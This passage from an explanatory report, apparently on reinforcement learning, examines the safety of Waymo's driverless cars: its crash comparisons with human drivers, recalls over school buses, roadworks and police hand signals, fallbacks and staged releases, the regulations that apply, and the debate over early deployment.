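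In the formula for H, exo-feedback changes p(x). Suppose a pedestrian steps out close to the car in one in 1,000 encounters, and the policy hits one in 10,000 of those who do. The collision rate is then one in 10 million encounters. If people learn that driverless cars always brake for them, and start stepping out in one in 50 encounters, the rate rises to one in 500,000 without any change to the policy.

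In San Francisco in July 2023, for example, activists from a group called Safe Street Rebel discovered that putting a traffic cone on the bonnet of a driverless car would immobilise it, and they published videos showing others how. Testing this scenario would have seemed pointless beforehand, because it almost never happened. The incident was a deliberate protest, so it is poor evidence about slower changes in how pedestrians and drivers behave. Those changes are much harder to measure, because nobody can observe the same city without the cars.

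### How Waymo's cars compare with human drivers

Waymo publishes the largest comparison with human drivers. Over 271.3 million driverless miles, its cars were in about 182 crashes with injuries, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,023 that human drivers would have been in. The Waymo count comes from reports that companies must submit to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety. The human rate comes from police records in the same areas, with more weight on the places where Waymo drives most.

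Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate upward because about 32% of crashes with injuries never appear in police records. This estimate is uncertain, but without the correction the reduction would still be about 74%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) used its own method and reached a similar figure for crashes with injuries, a reduction of 81%. It found 68% fewer crashes overall. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS researchers examined 736 crashes of automated cars from several companies and judged that a typical driver would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these. The result depends on the researchers' judgement of what people report, and the data end in 2024, so they don't cover later software.

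Both comparisons use all human drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones. Waymo explains that comparing with sober drivers alone would be difficult because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo's figures also leave out motorways and contain hardly any driving in snow.

Waymo's cars also have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. They had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from human drivers. The difference was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with 169 expected. These make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of the human ones. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and doesn't separate those in which its car hit another vehicle from those in which its car was hit. If its cars were hit from behind in most of the front-to-rear crashes, then most were of a kind that Chae and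 colleagues' simulator couldn't produce.

### Three situations that Waymo's cars mishandled

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped but drove on too early. Waymo explained why in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that keeps them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting for a bus as blocking it and make the car move.

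In November, Waymo updated the software so that staying stopped for the bus takes priority. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, so a safety measure based on collisions would have recorded nothing.

The update may not have solved the problem. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the school district in Austin listed at least five violations after Waymo told it about a software fix. NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026. Most of the violations it covers happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

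NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases in Phoenix in April 2026 in which Waymo cars drove past signs closing a motorway ramp for roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed motorway lanes. Waymo says the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the roadworks, or both. It stopped driving on motorways, changed the cars' priorities, improved their recognition of roadworks and made them slow down when they might be in a roadworks area.

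Waymo's cars began returning to motorways on 25 June. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports eleven more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, again without a collision. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's motorways, and Waymo suspended motorway driving in the rest of the country.

The third failure, in May 2026, did end in a collision. A police officer directing traffic signalled by hand for a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then hid the officer. According to AutoSpies, the car moved forward because the junction looked clear, and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo finished updating the software for such junctions on 6 November.

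In Markov decision process terms, the officer's order was still part of the state after the officer was no longer in the observation. A policy has to remember the order to act correctly, much as the cooks in the kitchen tests had to remember whether their partner had moved. This describes what the task requires and doesn't establish how Waymo's software works or which component failed.

The public evidence also doesn't establish that reinforcement learning caused these failures. Waymo's recall filings on school buses and roadworks don't mention it. Waymo researchers have published experiments that use it, including *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), which combines it with learning from recorded human driving, but research papers don't show what software runs in the cars. A badly weighted reward could make a car prioritize the wrong hazard, but a rule written by an engineer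 could just as well do so.

### Limits, fallbacks and gradual release

Until developers fix a failure, they can reduce the harm from it by restricting where and when the policy operates. Engineers call the permitted roads, speeds and weather the operational design domain. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected the water and slowed down but drove on. On the same day, Waymo stopped its cars from operating at times and places with a higher risk of such floods while it worked on a permanent remedy.

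A restriction like this works well if the danger is predictable. Suppose 2% of trips happen during flood warnings, and these trips include 90% of encounters with flooded roads. Cancelling them removes most of the flood danger while leaving the other 98% of trips unaffected. Restrictions help less with hazards that appear without warning. A map can show planned roadworks, but not a lane that workers closed ten minutes ago.

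A fallback controller is a simpler system that takes over when the main policy fails or leaves its permitted conditions, usually to bring the car to a safe stop. If the policy fails once in 100,000 episodes and the fallback misses one failure in 100, the combined failure rate is one in 10 million, provided the two fail independently. But if half of the policy's failures happen because it doesn't recognise roadworks, and the fallback uses the same recognition software, the fallback will miss all of those failures. The combined rate is then about one in 200,000, fifty times as high.

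Stopping can also create problems. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* mentions robotaxis that shut down during a power cut in San Francisco. A stationary car on a motorway is dangerous, so Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that has entered roadworks.

In a staged release, a developer gives a new version to a few cars first. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo begins with closed courses and then tests in phases on public roads. Staged releases are good at catching common faults but can miss rare ones. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week. If a new version causes a serious failure once in 100,000 trips and 1% of trips use it, one week of testing has only about a 5% chance of revealing the fault. Once the whole fleet used that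 version, about five such failures would occur every week.

The school bus fault got through this stage. According to Waymo's filing, the software was released on 20 August and broadly deployed by mid-September, but the first known incident was on 22 September. Monitoring then worked better, since Waymo's own staff found that incident without a citation or complaint. Even so, eight weeks passed before every car had the fix. Monitoring also depends on someone deciding beforehand what to look for.

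Developers need to repeat their tests after each update, including tests of parts they didn't change. The feature for priority vehicles was old and became a problem only in combination with the new predictions. Waymo's safety record covers 271.3 million miles driven by many versions of the software, so it is better evidence about how the company develops and checks its cars than about the latest version.

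### What rules and standards require

The most relevant technical standard is ISO 21448, from 2022, which covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example because a sensor or algorithm can't cope with a situation. It classifies scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Under the standard, developers should make the known hazards acceptably safe and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is low enough. The standard is voluntary, and it can't specify how to count scenarios that nobody has thought of.

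The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes vehicle regulations that many countries adopt, though the United States does not. Its Regulation 157 covers systems that drive a car in its lane on motorways while a person remains available to take over. These systems must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and a collision counts as preventable if a competent and careful human driver could avoid it. UNECE has also drawn up a broader regulation for automated driving, which relies on a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough.

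Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup plans. If a system keeps learning in use, its developers must also guard against feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. This rule covers part of exo-feedback, but not a pedestrian who learns to step out in front of cars. Article 15 doesn't apply yet, and when it does, it won't bind carmakers directly, because cars come under the EU's separate law on vehicle approval.

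In the United States, companies certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mainly intervenes afterwards through investigations and recalls. It opened its first school bus investigation because of a media report, according to its letter to Waymo. Companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, as IIHS points out. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but other companies don't, so outsiders can't calculate how often those companies' cars crash.

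California requires permits for driverless fleets and can restrict them. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that rules adopted in April 2026 let the state impose targeted limits on a fleet. The motorway ban is one such limit, and it stays in place until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to roadworks and emergency vehicles. The cars may still drive on city streets. None of these rules requires a Reward Report or anything like it, so a regulator may learn what a car did without learning which design choice led to it.

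### Beating the average or limiting the worst failures

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves argued for deploying driverless cars early in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing the cars on the road once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Across hundreds of scenarios, early deployment saved more lives in nearly all cases, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more over several decades.

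The benefit of deploying driverless cars early depends largely on whether deployment helps them improve. Suppose a country has 1,000 road deaths a year, and driverless cars do a fifth of the driving as soon as they are allowed. If they are 10% safer than human drivers, they prevent 20 deaths a year. If experience on the road makes them 90% safer after five years, they prevent 180 a year from then on, for a total of 1,000 over the first decade. If they would take ten years to improve whether or not they were deployed, deploying them early prevents only 200 deaths.

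In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and Widen argue against judging safety by average harm alone. They say a car should also not drive negligently or shift risk onto vulnerable people, even if total harm falls. For example, a car that saves ten passengers but kills five additional pedestrians reduces total deaths while shifting risk onto pedestrians who never agreed to it.

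The incident on 18 May, when seven Waymo cars drove into closed lanes, also supports this side. Human drivers make different mistakes in different places, but when thousands of cars run the same software, a bad update or an unusual event can cause many failures at once. A low average over previous years doesn't rule that out.

No test can prove that a policy has no terrible failures left, so requiring such proof would keep every driverless car off the road. If the thresholds Kalra and Groves compare applied to crashes with injuries, Waymo's record on city streets would meet all but the strictest. Keeping Waymo's cars off those streets because of hazards nobody has identified would probably cause more injuries than it prevented.

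The case for deployment on motorways is weaker even when judged on average performance, because Waymo's comparison excludes them. A regulator can also reasonably ask for a limit on a known hazard. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter closed lanes in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters with roadworks, Waymo would need about 3,000 varied encounters without an error, all with the same software. CBS News reports that the company is continuing its motorway tests with specialists behind the wheel, so it can collect this evidence without sending driverless cars towards people working on the road.
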